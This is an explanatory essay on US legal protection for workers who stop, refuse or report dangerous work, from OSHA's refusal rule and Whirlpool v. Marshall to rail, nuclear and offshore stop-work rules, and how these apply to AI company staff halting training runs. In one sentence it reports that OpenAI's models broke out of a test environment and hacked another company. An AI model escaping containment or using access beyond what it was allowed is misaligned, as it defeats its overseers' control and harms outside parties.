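# Legal protection from retaliation for employees who halt dangerous work, and its application to AI companies

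## Stopping work, refusing work and reporting danger

US anti-retaliation law restricts how employers may treat workers who object to work that could hurt people. It consists of federal and state statutes, many of them specific to one industry, such as nuclear power, railroads, airlines or pipelines. Each forbids employers to retaliate against workers for certain acts, and retaliation includes demotion and blacklisting as well as firing. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, investigates complaints under many of these statutes. This law is now relevant to AI companies too, because the people who train a model are likely to be the first to notice a problem with it.

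OSHA's *Department of Labor finds New Mexico company wrongfully fired inspector* (2026) describes a case from Watonga, Oklahoma, in which an inspector on a natural gas pipeline complained that the construction crew was laying pipe without following federal regulations. The inspector used "stop work authority" to halt the installation and called in an independent testing company to check. The inspector's employer, Legacy Energy and Distribution, confirmed that the concerns were valid and then fired the inspector.

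### Three acts and what they cost

The inspector stopped the job and told somebody else about the problem. The inspector could also have declined to do their own part and let the crew carry on. Stopping work, reporting danger and refusing work are different acts and need separate names.

- Reporting is telling a manager, regulator or legislator about a danger or violation while the work continues.
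- A work refusal is a worker's own decision not to do a task thought dangerous or unlawful. Others may carry on.
- A stop-work order halts the job for everyone on it. A worker can give one only under stop-work authority, which is a rule or company policy that lets any worker, whatever their rank, order a dangerous job to stop.

Halting work includes refusing to do it and ordering it to stop, because both interrupt work. Reporting a danger does not interrupt work, so a statute that protects only reporting does not protect a worker who halts a job.

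When a worker on a pipe-laying crew reports a danger, the employer loses little that day because the crew keeps working. Costs come later if a regulator turns up or the pipe has to be dug up, and a mistaken report may cost almost nothing. A refusal costs the employer one person's labor, and the supervisor can often give the task to someone else. That is harder if the task is signing off on other people's work, where one refusal can hold up all of it. A stop-work order immediately idles the whole crew and its machinery, and the employer pays for that whether or not the danger was real.

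The worker's own risk rises in roughly the same order. A worker can report a danger anonymously but can't refuse a task anonymously, since the supervisor who gave the instruction knows who declined it and may see the refusal as plain insubordination. Someone who stops a job has to answer for everybody's lost hours, and if no danger turns up, everyone on site knows who was wrong. Reporting is the safest of these acts for the worker, but it leaves the danger in place until someone acts on the report.

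Stopping can also cause harm. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), an article on the law of halting AI systems, uses as its simplest example the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press without permission. Pressing it needlessly can injure riders, but failing to press it can be worse. In February 2026, a man fell and got caught in the steps of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Although none of the riders would have risked their jobs by pressing the button, they passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later.

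One federal rule gives people who work for Energy Department contractors the right to stop work, refuse work and report danger "without reprisal", according to the text reproduced on FindLaw. The conditions differ for each act.

| Act | Right | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | "Express concerns related to worker safety and health" | None |
| Work refusal | "Decline to perform an assigned task" | The worker reasonably believes that the task poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm to the worker, and that there is too little time to go through normal channels |
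| Stop-work order | "Stop work" | The worker discovers that employees are exposed to imminent danger or another serious hazard, and uses the authority "in a justifiable and responsible manner" under the site's procedures |

The right to stop work is in some respects broader than the right to refuse it. Employees can refuse work only because of danger to themselves, but they can stop it because of danger to any employee, and the hazard need not be imminent if it is serious. The time condition is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because a separate paragraph of the rule, on the procedures employers must set up, also applies it to stopping. Neither right covers danger that falls only on people outside the site, who would bear most of the feared harm from an AI model.

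Workers are more likely to learn about these rights from a poster than from the regulations. The Department of Energy's (2024) poster gives each right a single line. It omits the time condition on refusals and the requirement to follow site procedures when stopping work, so a worker who relied on it alone could halt a job in good faith and still not be covered by the rule.

### At-will employment and the company promise

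Most American workers have no protection like the Energy Department's rule. Employment is presumed to be at will in every state except Montana, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). An at-will employer can dismiss an employee at any time, for any legal reason or none, and can change the terms of the job without notice. The employee can also leave at any time.

A company's own grant of stop-work authority gives workers less legal protection than it seems to. The company can tell every new hire that anyone may stop a job without being punished, but if it then fires someone for doing so, the broken promise gives that worker weak grounds for a legal claim. The worker could argue that the safety policy created an implied contract. Courts in 41 states and the District of Columbia recognize such contracts, by the National Conference of State Legislatures' count, but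 workers find them hard to prove, and employers can prevent such claims by printing a disclaimer that company policies create no contractual rights. Employers can also reserve the right to change the policy at any time. The worker could also argue that they relied on the promise and were harmed as a result. Some courts reject that argument outright, reasoning that nobody can reasonably rely on a promise of employment that either side may end at will.

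Another exception covers firings that offend public policy, such as dismissing someone who refuses to commit perjury or who reports a violation of the law. But most states that recognize it look only to their constitutions and statutes for public policy, so a company safety manual doesn't count as a source, and refusing work that is dangerous but lawful may not be protected. NCSL found that about seventeen states also have statutes protecting private-sector employees in general who report an employer's wrongdoing, though its overview is undated and its reading list stops at 2007, so the number may well have changed.

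Montana has a different default rule. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Elements of wrongful discharge* (2023), a firing is wrongful if it lacked good cause and the employee had finished the probationary period. It is also wrongful if the employer "materially violated an express provision of its own written personnel policy" and so deprived the employee of a fair chance to keep the job. A written promise not to punish anyone for stopping work would seem to fit that clause. The law limits damages to four years of lost wages and benefits, with interest.

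### The five parts of a retaliation claim

An anti-retaliation statute bars employers from firing workers for protected activity but otherwise leaves at-will employment in place. The nuclear industry's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, for example, states that an employee's protected activity "does not automatically render him or her immune from discharge or discipline" for legitimate reasons. So the worker has to connect the punishment to the protected act.

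OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists four elements that are common to all 25 of the statutes under which the agency investigates complaints. The remedy makes a fifth part. In the Oklahoma pipeline case they look like this:

1. Protected activity: the worker did something for which the statute forbids punishment. The inspector reported violations of pipeline safety law.
2. Employer's knowledge: someone who made or influenced the decision knew of the act, or suspected it. Legacy knew enough about the inspector's concerns to confirm them.
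3. Adverse action: the employer did something that would discourage a reasonable employee from engaging in protected activity. Here that was firing, but denying overtime, cutting hours or reassigning the worker can also qualify.
4. Causal link, which OSHA calls "nexus": the employer acted because of the protected activity. Legacy gave other reasons, namely that the inspector had not followed the chain of command and had not completed the probationary period. OSHA didn't accept them.
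5. Remedy: what the employer must do to put things right. OSHA ordered Legacy to reinstate the inspector and to pay back wages, interest and compensatory damages, more than $35,000 in total.

OSHA's announcement describes the Pipeline Safety Improvement Act as protecting employees who report violations. The inspector had both reported violations and stopped work, so the agency didn't need to decide whether the Act would have protected a stop-work order alone. Its list of typical protected activities includes "refusing to perform unsafe or illegal work" but not stopping the job for everyone, though the list gives examples and isn't meant to be complete.

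The difference between refusing work and stopping it also applies to AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a proposal for how the US government might safely run a single national project to build human-level AI, uses stop-work programs in construction and manufacturing as a model. Hastings-Woodhouse cautions in a footnote that the Supreme Court upheld a limited right to refuse dangerous work in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), but that any such right would let an individual decline their own duties, not halt the whole project.

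Employers have the most room to dispute the causal link, because they can nearly always point to some other reason for punishing the employee. When an employee stops a job, that reason can be hard to separate from the protected act. A junior employee who halts a crew on their own authority, for example, has almost by definition gone around the chain of command. AI companies have faced similar disputes over why employees were fired. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported that three former workers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Speaking out is closer to reporting danger than to halting work, so even a clear win for the three would not settle much about employees who stop work.

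### Is legal protection a precondition for halting?

These laws compensate fired workers, but they are also meant to influence what workers do before anyone is fired, which assumes that protected workers are more likely to stop or report dangerous work. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make a version of this claim about AI companies in *Who Can Say No?*. They argue that control means being able to stop a system as well as warn about it, and that whoever says no needs the protection Toyota gives its assembly workers, any of whom can pull a cord and stop the factory without punishment. Toyota's protection is a company practice, though, so the example doesn't show that a statute is needed. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* does address the law, but only for reporting, and argues that AI employees who can't tell whether the law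 protects them are less likely to raise a potentially catastrophic problem.

Applied to halting, the claim that anti-retaliation law is a precondition could mean any of these:

- Nobody halts without it. This is the literal reading, and it is easy to test. One worker who had no legal protection and halted a job anyway would refute it.
- Halting is unreliable without it. Some people will stop a job at the risk of their own, but nobody planning for safety can count on them. A single brave worker doesn't touch this version. Testing it takes evidence about how often unprotected workers see a danger and let the job run, and about whether fear of punishment is the reason.
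- It is enough by itself. Protect workers and they will halt when they should. Strictly this isn't about a precondition at all, since it amounts to saying that nothing else is missing, such as training, a clear procedure or a supervisor who takes a stop well. Protected workers who recognize a danger and still keep going would count against it.

The claim that nobody halts dangerous work without legal protection implies that halting is unreliable without it, but halting could be unreliable even if some people still do it unprotected. Either view is compatible with thinking that protection alone isn't enough to make halting reliable.

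Legal protection may also come only after a worker has lost the job. The pipeline inspector was covered by a federal statute but lost the job anyway, and OSHA later ordered Legacy to reinstate them. A law can affect the decision to halt work only through what the worker believes about it at the time, and OSHA didn't say whether this inspector had heard of the Act.

At an AI company, halting work could mean stopping a training run (the long computation that produces or improves a model) partway through, refusing to start one, or refusing to release a finished model. Companies made decisions of all three kinds in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Anthropic put off the start of training for its next model until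 at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI also held back a model called Astra for more testing because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). These were company decisions, and under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations of an internal safety group. An engineer who, on their own judgment, declined to start a run would be refusing work. One who shut a run down for everybody would need stop-work authority, which Hastings-Woodhouse would give even to low-level technical staff, for a short initial pause. One who wrote to a regulator while the run went on would be reporting, and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some employees who do this.

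## When US law protects a worker who refuses dangerous work

US law gives workers no general right to refuse dangerous work, whether they are an engineer who declines to start a training run or a maintenance worker who declines to climb onto a broken platform. The law most likely to cover either of them is section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, because it applies to nearly every private employer. It forbids employers to punish workers for using a right that the Act gives them, but refusing work isn't normally one of those rights. Under OSHA's regulation on the section (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019), an employer "would not ordinarily be in violation" by disciplining an employee who refuses normal work over an alleged hazard.

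The Act deals with hazards mainly through inspections. A worker can ask OSHA to inspect, and if the inspector finds an imminent danger, the Labor Department can ask a federal court to order the employer to remove it or to keep people out of the area. This process takes time, so the regulation makes an exception for workers who can't wait for it.

### The conditions of the OSHA rule

The exception is 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2). OSHA breaks it into five conditions, and a refusal must meet all of them. In the memo *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, Garrahan (2016), then head of OSHA's whistleblower directorate, explained the conditions to regional staff who had been misapplying them.

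Good faith concerns what the worker actually believed. According to OSHA's public guidance, *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, the worker must "genuinely believe that an imminent danger exists". Someone who refuses work because it's unpleasant, or to gain leverage in a pay dispute, fails this condition even if the hazard turns out to be real.

The fear also has to be reasonable, meaning that "a reasonable person, under the circumstances then confronting the employee" would see "a real danger of death or serious injury". The rule can therefore protect a worker who turns out to be wrong, if the mistake was reasonable at the time. OSHA's documents are inconsistent about how immediate the danger has to be. The public guidance requires an imminent danger, but under the investigators' checklist attached to Garrahan's memo, the risk need not be "imminent". The regulation doesn't use the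 word, though it refers to "the urgency of the situation". The difference could decide a case about fumes that injure people over months.

The worker must also have had no reasonable alternative to refusing. Investigators check whether the worker could have done another task instead or easily done the same task more safely.

The condition about time has caused the most trouble. The situation must be too urgent for the worker to use "regular statutory enforcement channels" to get the danger removed, which the Supreme Court has read to mean that there was no time to tell OSHA. Some investigators had turned this into a rule that the worker must have phoned OSHA first, and dismissed complaints from people who hadn't. Garrahan told them to ask instead whether the worker had a reasonable opportunity to call. In one of her examples, a pipefitter was welding inside a building when the power failed.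 He stopped, and eventually left the site while it was still dark. OSHA dismissed his complaint partly because he hadn't gone to a regulator, although he had no warning of the outage. In another, an employer told a laborer to use a forklift, and fired him about ten minutes after he refused. The laborer said nobody had trained him to drive it.

Finally, the worker must, "where possible", have asked the employer to correct the condition and failed to get it corrected. A refusal therefore usually follows a complaint, which is itself protected activity. Garrahan describes a laborer who sorted solid waste with what he said was the wrong protective equipment, and whose hands became infected. He complained, the employer sent him back to the same site, he complained again, and the employer fired him for insubordination. In her view, his refusal probably didn't meet the conditions, but his complaints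 were protected activity and OSHA should not have dismissed the case.

OSHA closed 165 complaints in fiscal year 2014 and 138 in 2015 because the only protected activity claimed was a refusal that fell outside the rule. Those were 3.9% and 3.3% of the section 11(c) complaints it closed administratively. About 22% of the cases that its review panels discussed in 2014 involved a possible misapplication of the rule. These figures are a decade old, and they don't show how many refusals OSHA found to be valid. They suggest that workers deciding on the spot whether to refuse would have struggled to predict whether the rule protected them, since OSHA's own staff seem to have sometimes misapplied it.

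The rule fits AI engineers poorly. It protects workers who refuse to expose themselves to danger, but most of the people a dangerous model might hurt are outside the workplace. A training run can last weeks or months, so an engineer would usually have time to contact a regulator. However, OSHA has no standards for AI models, and its inspectors could do little about a dangerous one.

### Whirlpool v. Marshall

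The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). According to the opinion, which FindLaw reprints, Whirlpool made household appliances at a plant in Marion, Ohio, where overhead conveyors carried the parts. The company had hung a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor to catch parts that fell. Maintenance workers spent several hours a week clearing the screen, and though they could usually stand on its steel frames, they sometimes had to step onto the mesh. Several had fallen partly through it, and one had fallen to the floor and survived. The company started to install heavier mesh in 1973, but hadn't finished when a maintenance worker fell through the screen on June 28, 1974, and died. It then forbade maintenance workers to step on the screen or its frames.

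Nine days later, two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, told the maintenance superintendent that the screen was still unsafe. He disagreed, but let them point out the bad spots to their foreman. On July 9 they asked the plant's safety director for the contact details of the local OSHA office. He warned them that they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing, but gave them the details. Deemer spoke to OSHA the same day.

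On the following night shift, the foreman walked along some of the frames and then ordered the two men to do their usual work on a section of the old screen. The order seems to have violated the company's new directive. The men refused, and the company made them punch out, withheld pay for the six hours left in the shift, and later put written reprimands in their files. Both men were back at work the next day.

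The Labor Department sued on their behalf. The District Court found that their fear was genuine, that the danger was real and that they had no reasonable alternative, but it ruled against them because it thought the regulation went further than the Act allowed. The federal appeals court for the region, the Sixth Circuit, reversed. Two other appeals courts had already ruled the opposite way, in New Orleans in 1977 and in Denver in 1978, according to the Communications Workers of America guide *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work*. In the New Orleans case, *Marshall v. Daniel Construction Company Inc*, Judge Clark wrote that the government accused the company of firing the worker for refusing.

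Whirlpool argued that Congress had considered giving workers this power and decided against it. One House bill had contained a "strike with pay" clause, which would have let employees stay away from a toxic substance on full pay if the employer hadn't dealt with it within 60 days. Congress dropped that clause and also rejected provisions that would have let Labor Department officials shut down all or part of a plant without going to court. The company said it made no sense to deny that authority to government experts but give it to any employee.

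A unanimous Court disagreed. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the "strike with pay" clause had nothing to do with sudden mortal danger, and that Congress had objected mainly to the pay. Congress had also opposed letting government officials shut down workplaces without a judge, but the regulation gave officials no new powers. The Court found the regulation a permissible reading of the Act because the Act didn't address the question, its purpose was to prevent deaths, and inspectors can't be everywhere.

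Much of this reasoning depends on the rule's limits. Stewart wrote that it gives workers no power to make the employer fix the hazard or "to clear the dangerous workplace of others". Nothing in the rule would have stopped the foreman from sending two other men onto the screen that night. A worker who refuses also risks a court later finding the refusal unreasonable or in bad faith, in which case the employer may punish the worker. The Court cited these limits to explain why the rule did "not remotely resemble" the bills that Congress had rejected. A rule that let one employee shut down a plant would have resembled those bills much more closely, so it would be difficult to stretch section 11(c) to cover stop-work authority.

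The Court's opinion states that the regulation doesn't require employers to pay workers for the time they refuse to work. But a footnote leaves open whether withholding six hours' pay from Deemer and Cornwell was discrimination, and returns that question to the District Court. The Court defined discrimination as treating one employee worse than others in a similar position. An employer that normally pays workers who are idle through no fault of their own, but docks the ones who refuse dangerous work, might therefore still break the law. Accounts of the case sometimes overstate what the Court said about pay. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981) summarized the case as making clear that employers have "no obligation to pay workers" for the time they refuse to work.

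### The rule since Loper Bright

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the 1984 doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. The refusal rule seems vulnerable to challenge under this standard because it is an agency's reading of an Act that doesn't mention refusing work.

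No court appears to have questioned the rule since then, and there are good reasons to expect it to survive. *Whirlpool* predates *Chevron* and relied on *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), which lets judges give weight to an agency's view when they find it persuasive. *Loper Bright* left *Skidmore* in place. The justices in *Whirlpool* also examined the Act's language, purpose and history themselves. Even the older decisions that did rest on *Chevron* remain "subject to statutory stare decisis" under *Loper Bright*, as quoted in *Loper Bright 2.0* (Kezele, Maule and Latta, 2026), so courts should follow them unless there is some special reason not to. Lower courts can't overrule the Supreme Court in any case.

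Other workplace regulations have fared worse in court. In August 2025 the Sixth Circuit, which had sided with Deemer and Cornwell, refused to follow a long-standing regulation on when an employer is liable for harassment by a customer. It treated the regulation as mere interpretive guidance, according to Foley & Lardner's *Loper Bright's Evolving Application In Labor Case Appeals*. OSHA also calls its refusal rule interpretive. The Fifth Circuit struck down an OSHA rule on recording mental illnesses because it read the Act's word "illnesses" to cover only physical ones, according to Amundsen Davis' *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Mental Health Recordkeeping Rule*. *Loper Bright in Action* (2025), a set of slides from the congressional workplace office OCWR, notes that the court in *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* doubted that *Skidmore* still has much effect. The Congressional Research Service's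 *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* adds that courts may re-examine grants of authority to agencies more generally.

The more likely effect is on attempts to widen the rule. OSHA could once have reinterpreted "serious injury" or "dangerous condition" to cover new kinds of risk and expected some deference from the courts. It can no longer count on that deference, so protection for refusing to build a dangerous AI model would probably have to come from Congress or a state.

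### Walkouts and union contracts

Workers can also refuse dangerous work under labor law, though the conditions are quite different. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for their "mutual aid or protection". In *Whirlpool*, the Court noted in passing that this includes a right to strike over safety.

Employees don't need a union to be protected by the National Labor Relations Act. In January 1959 the furnace failed at a Baltimore machine shop, and seven nonunion workers went home because of the cold. The company fired them under a rule against leaving without the foreman's permission. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962), the Supreme Court held that the Act protected them even though they hadn't made a specific demand before leaving, and that it didn't matter whether walking out was reasonable. The workers would almost certainly have lost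 under the OSHA rule, because a cold workshop poses little real danger of death.

The National Labor Relations Act's protection has gaps. An employer can't fire people for an ordinary strike over working conditions but can hire permanent replacements for them. Employees also usually can't refuse only the task they object to while being paid for the rest, because the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, treats that as an unprotected partial strike. The action must concern the employees' own interests. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the Board held that the Act didn't protect nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat at their facility, because they had called for their patients' sake. A team of AI researchers who walked out over harm to the public could be unprotected for the same reason.

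The Act protects "concerted" activity, so a person who refuses alone is in a weaker position unless the refusal rests on a union contract. James Brown drove a garbage truck for City Disposal Systems in Michigan, and the company fired him for refusing to take out a truck that he believed had faulty brakes. His union's contract barred the company from sending out unsafe vehicles. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), the Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that an employee who honestly and reasonably invokes a right in such a contract is acting in concert with everyone who bargained for it. Brown didn't have to mention the contract or be right about the brakes. Another driver, Kenneth Prill, also refused to drive a vehicle with bad brakes, but he had no union contract. In *Meyers Industries*, decided the same year, the Board held that Prill had acted only for himself and that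 the Act did not protect him.

Most union contracts prohibit strikes while they are in force. But under Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, stopping work in good faith "because of abnormally dangerous conditions for work" does not count as a strike. In *Gateway Coal Co. v. United Mine Workers* (1974), miners in Pennsylvania walked out after the company reinstated two foremen who had recorded normal airflow when the ventilation had partly failed. The appeals court thought an honest belief in the danger was enough, even if unjustified, but the Supreme Court required "ascertainable, objective evidence" that conditions were abnormally dangerous. Such evidence is easier to produce for bad air in a mine than for an AI model still in training.

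The labor statutes also exclude supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgment to assign, direct or discipline others. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court extended the exclusion to managers who shape company policy. The head of a training team at an AI company may well count as a supervisor or a manager, so the employees who can best see the risk and have the most power to halt a run would often have the least protection under labor law. Section 11(c) does not exclude supervisors or managers, though its other conditions still apply.

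### Statutes for particular industries

Congress has written rules that protect workers more in some industries. They differ mainly in whose safety must be at risk and in whether a worker may refuse an order simply because it is illegal.

**Mining.** The anti-retaliation clause of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 doesn't mention refusing work. The right comes from the Senate committee's report on the bill, which *Whirlpool* quotes in a footnote. The committee wanted the clause to cover miners who refuse to work in conditions they believe to be "unsafe or unhealthful", a lower threshold than death or serious injury. Under the decisions of the commission that hears mine safety cases, a miner needs a good-faith, reasonable belief that there is a hazard, and should normally tell the operator about it. In a 1985 case against Consolidation Coal, the commission also accepted a refusal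 based on danger to another miner. The Act covers anyone who works in a mine, including supervisors.

**Trucking.** The statute reprinted in OSHA's *Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)* covers drivers, mechanics, freight handlers and others whose work directly affects commercial vehicle safety, including independent contractors while they are driving. They may refuse to operate a vehicle if they reasonably fear that its condition will cause serious injury "to the employee or the public", or if the trip would break a federal safety rule. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Surface Transportation Assistance Act* (2019) gives the example of a driver whose employer wants a load taken from New York to Georgia within 20 hours. The trip takes about 14 hours of driving, and drivers may not do it without a ten-hour break. The driver engages in protected activity by taking the break and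 arriving after 24 hours.

A federal appeals court held in *Koch Foods v. Department of Labor* (2013) that a driver who refuses a trip as illegal is protected only if the trip really is illegal, so a reasonable but mistaken belief isn't enough. A driver who refuses for fear of an accident has more room for error. OSHA's guidance is inconsistent on whether a driver who refuses an illegal trip must first have asked the employer to fix the problem. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* applies that condition to both kinds of refusal, while the desk aid mentions it only for refusals over danger.

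Courts have also had to decide what counts as refusing. In *TransAm Trucking v. Administrative Review Board* (2016), the brakes on a driver's trailer had frozen on a bitterly cold night and the heater in his cab had failed. The company told him to stay with the trailer, and fired him after he unhitched it and drove off to get warm. The appeals court held that he had refused to operate the vehicle, because operating it included staying in control of it while parked. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now on the Supreme Court, dissented, arguing that the driver had operated the truck by driving it away.

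**Railroads.** Rail workers fall outside the National Labor Relations Act, so their own statute, which OSHA reproduces in *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, matters more. An employee may "refuse to violate or assist in the violation of" any federal law or regulation on rail safety or security, even if nobody is in imminent danger. A refusal over a hazard must meet conditions much like those of the OSHA rule, including "an imminent danger of death or serious injury". The statute doesn't specify whose death or injury, so its wording could cover danger to passengers or people living near the line.

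Under the same conditions, another clause protects employees responsible for inspecting or repairing equipment, track or structures if they refuse "to authorize the use" of any they believe to be hazardous. Such a refusal comes close to stopping the job, since a railroad can't properly run trains over track that its inspector won't approve. OSHA's *National Transit Systems Security Act (NTSSA)* lists nearly identical conditions for public transit workers.

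**Nuclear power.** Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 covers employees of nuclear plant operators and other licensees, their contractors, and the Energy Department's nuclear contractors. It protects an employee who has "refused to engage in any practice made unlawful by" that Act or the Atomic Energy Act, "if the employee has identified the alleged illegality to the employer". The employee doesn't have to show that anyone was about to be hurt. Labor Department decisions since *Pensyl v. Catalytic* (1984) have also protected employees who refuse work they reasonably believe to be unsafe. That protection ends once managers have investigated the hazard, found the work safe and adequately explained why, even if the employee is an expert who still disagrees.

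**Energy Department contractors.** Under 10 CFR Part 708, people who work at the department's sites may refuse to take part in an activity that would break a federal health or safety law, or that gives them a reasonable fear of serious injury to themselves, other employees or members of the public. They must first ask the employer to correct the problem, and must report it to an official within 30 days of refusing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reasonable fear of serious injury* (2025), a fear is reasonable if a reasonable person would see "a substantial risk of a serious accident, injury, or impairment of health or safety", or if the employee lacks the training to take part safely. The right to stop work described in the previous section comes from separate rules, 10 CFR Part 851.

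| Law | Who it covers | Does danger to the public count? | Is an unlawful order enough? | Does it protect stopping the job for others? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSHA refusal rule | Nearly all private-sector employees | No, only danger to the worker | No | No |
| Mine Act | Anyone who works in a mine | Danger to other miners does; the public is less clear | Not by itself; the test is a hazard | Not expressly |
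| Trucking statute | Drivers, mechanics, freight handlers and others who affect vehicle safety | Yes | Yes, if the trip would really break a federal rule | No |
| Rail statute | Railroad employees; contractors' employees for unlawful orders only | The text doesn't rule it out | Yes | Partly: inspectors and repairers may refuse to approve equipment or track |
| Energy Reorganization Act | Employees of nuclear licensees and contractors | Workers needn't show any danger if the practice is unlawful | Yes, once the worker has pointed out the illegality | No |
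| Energy Department, Part 708 | Employees of the department's contractors | Yes | Yes, for health and safety laws | No |
| Energy Department, Part 851 | Employees of the department's contractors | No | No | Yes |

OSHA enforces other refusal clauses. A statute for seamen also covers danger to the public, and seven other laws let workers refuse a task they reasonably believe would violate the law in question. That standard is easier to meet than the rule for truckers, who must be right that the task would be a violation.

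### Stopping the job for others

Almost all these rules protect only a worker who refuses a particular task. Part 851 is the only one that gives workers an express right to stop work for other people. A recent rail case suggests how the other statutes might treat a worker who does so without an express right.

On May 3, 2024, a yardman at Union Pacific's yard in North Little Rock, Arkansas, saw lightning nearby and called a safety stand-down, a halt to work in the yard. He cited federal lightning guidance to his managers and refused to work until the storm had passed. The railroad removed him from service within minutes, charged him with insubordination and fired him at the end of the month. In June 2026, OSHA ordered the company to clear his record and to pay back wages, lost benefits and damages of at least $304,869, plus attorney's fees (gHale, *OSHA Orders Railroad to Reinstate Fired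 Worker*, 2026). Union Pacific disputes the order and has asked for a hearing before a Labor Department judge (Occupational Health & Safety, *OSHA Finds Railroad Retaliated Over Lightning Concerns*, 2026), so it may not stand.

According to his union's account, SMART-TD's *Local 221 and Vice Local Chairman Beau Turner*, OSHA found that at least four other employees at the yard had already been suspended in connection with lightning concerns. The agency had also put the company on notice about the problem after an inspection in February 2024, and it set punitive damages at $250,000, the most the statute allows. The union is not neutral, but on these points it is describing the agency's written findings.

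According to the union, OSHA treated as protected the workers' reports to managers (telling them about the guidelines, showing them weather data, and voicing fear of serious harm) and their refusal to go back to work. The list doesn't include the stand-down itself, although that was probably what annoyed the managers most. The Oklahoma pipeline inspector's case also left open whether stopping a job is itself protected. In practice, a worker who stops a job will nearly always have reported the danger and refused to continue as well, and can rely on those acts. But the employer can still argue that it punished the worker for stopping the job, not for reporting the danger. How well that argument works depends on the standard of proof, which varies by statute.

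These laws were also written for physical dangers such as falls, fumes, bad brakes and lightning, and the hazard is usually a condition of the workplace or the vehicle. The clauses on unlawful orders are an exception, because a worker can use them without showing that anyone was in danger. But they protect a worker only when a law already forbids the practice, and each clause applies only to the laws of a single industry.

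Part 708 comes closest to covering a refusal to build or run a dangerous AI model. It applies to any "activity, policy, or practice", it covers injury to the public, and it doesn't require the danger to be imminent or in the workplace. A contractor's employee at a national laboratory could plausibly meet its terms by refusing to work on a model out of a reasonable fear that it would help someone kill people. An engineer who refused the same work at a private AI company with no Energy Department contract couldn't use it.

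## Offshore drilling: a required power to stop work, with weaker legal protection behind it

Federal rules for offshore drilling require companies to let any worker stop a dangerous job for everyone on it. The statutes that protect work refusals in trucking, rail and mining don't require this. But the offshore rules give very little protection to a worker whose employer retaliates.

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), part of the Interior Department, regulates oil and gas work on the Outer Continental Shelf, the federal seabed beyond state waters. Each project there has an operator, the company in charge of drilling and production, but contractors do much of the work. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing eleven workers, BP was the operator, and Transocean supplied the rig and most of the crew. That October, BSEE's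 predecessor required every operator to adopt a safety and environmental management system, a written program for managing hazards. BSEE later required these programs to include stop-work authority (Federal Register, 2013).

### How the stop-work rule works

The rule is 30 CFR 250.1930. A companion section, 250.1931, covers "ultimate work authority", which means the final say over what happens on a facility. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* sets out the process as follows:

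1. Who may stop work: the operator's procedures must give "all personnel" the "responsibility and authority" to stop work or decline a task. Personnel means the operator's own employees and contracted workers.
2. On what ground: there must be an "imminent risk or danger", meaning a condition, activity or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.
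3. Who must obey: anyone who receives a notification to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job has to make sure that it stops in an orderly and safe way.
4. Who may restart: only the person with ultimate work authority, after deciding that the danger has passed or never existed. Someone must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable.

The rule covers both kinds of halting and allows them on broader grounds than OSHA's refusal rule does. A worker may act because of danger to other people, or because of a likely oil spill that would hurt nobody. Industry commenters wanted to limit the authority to risks that were "significant" as well as imminent, since most offshore work involves some danger. BSEE declined because significance is hard to measure, but said operators have flexibility to decide which activities and risks their stop-work programs need to address.

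A worker can pause a job, but the person with ultimate work authority decides when it restarts. The operator chooses that person, and the worker who called the stop has no vote on restarting and no appeal. One commenter suggested that the crew's immediate supervisor should decide, but BSEE preferred the person responsible for safety and operations across the whole facility, who must be on site. When a drilling rig is attached to a platform, one person must hold the authority over both.

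Operators must teach the procedures to new workers, review them at safety meetings and include them in the written hazard analysis for each job. BSEE doesn't seem to have expected heavy use of the power to stop work. In estimating the paperwork, it assumed that operators would document a decision to resume work a total of 26 times a year across the whole shelf, which then had 3,454 facilities, about 1,000 of them with crews on board. At that assumed rate, a typical crew would go decades without a formal stop.

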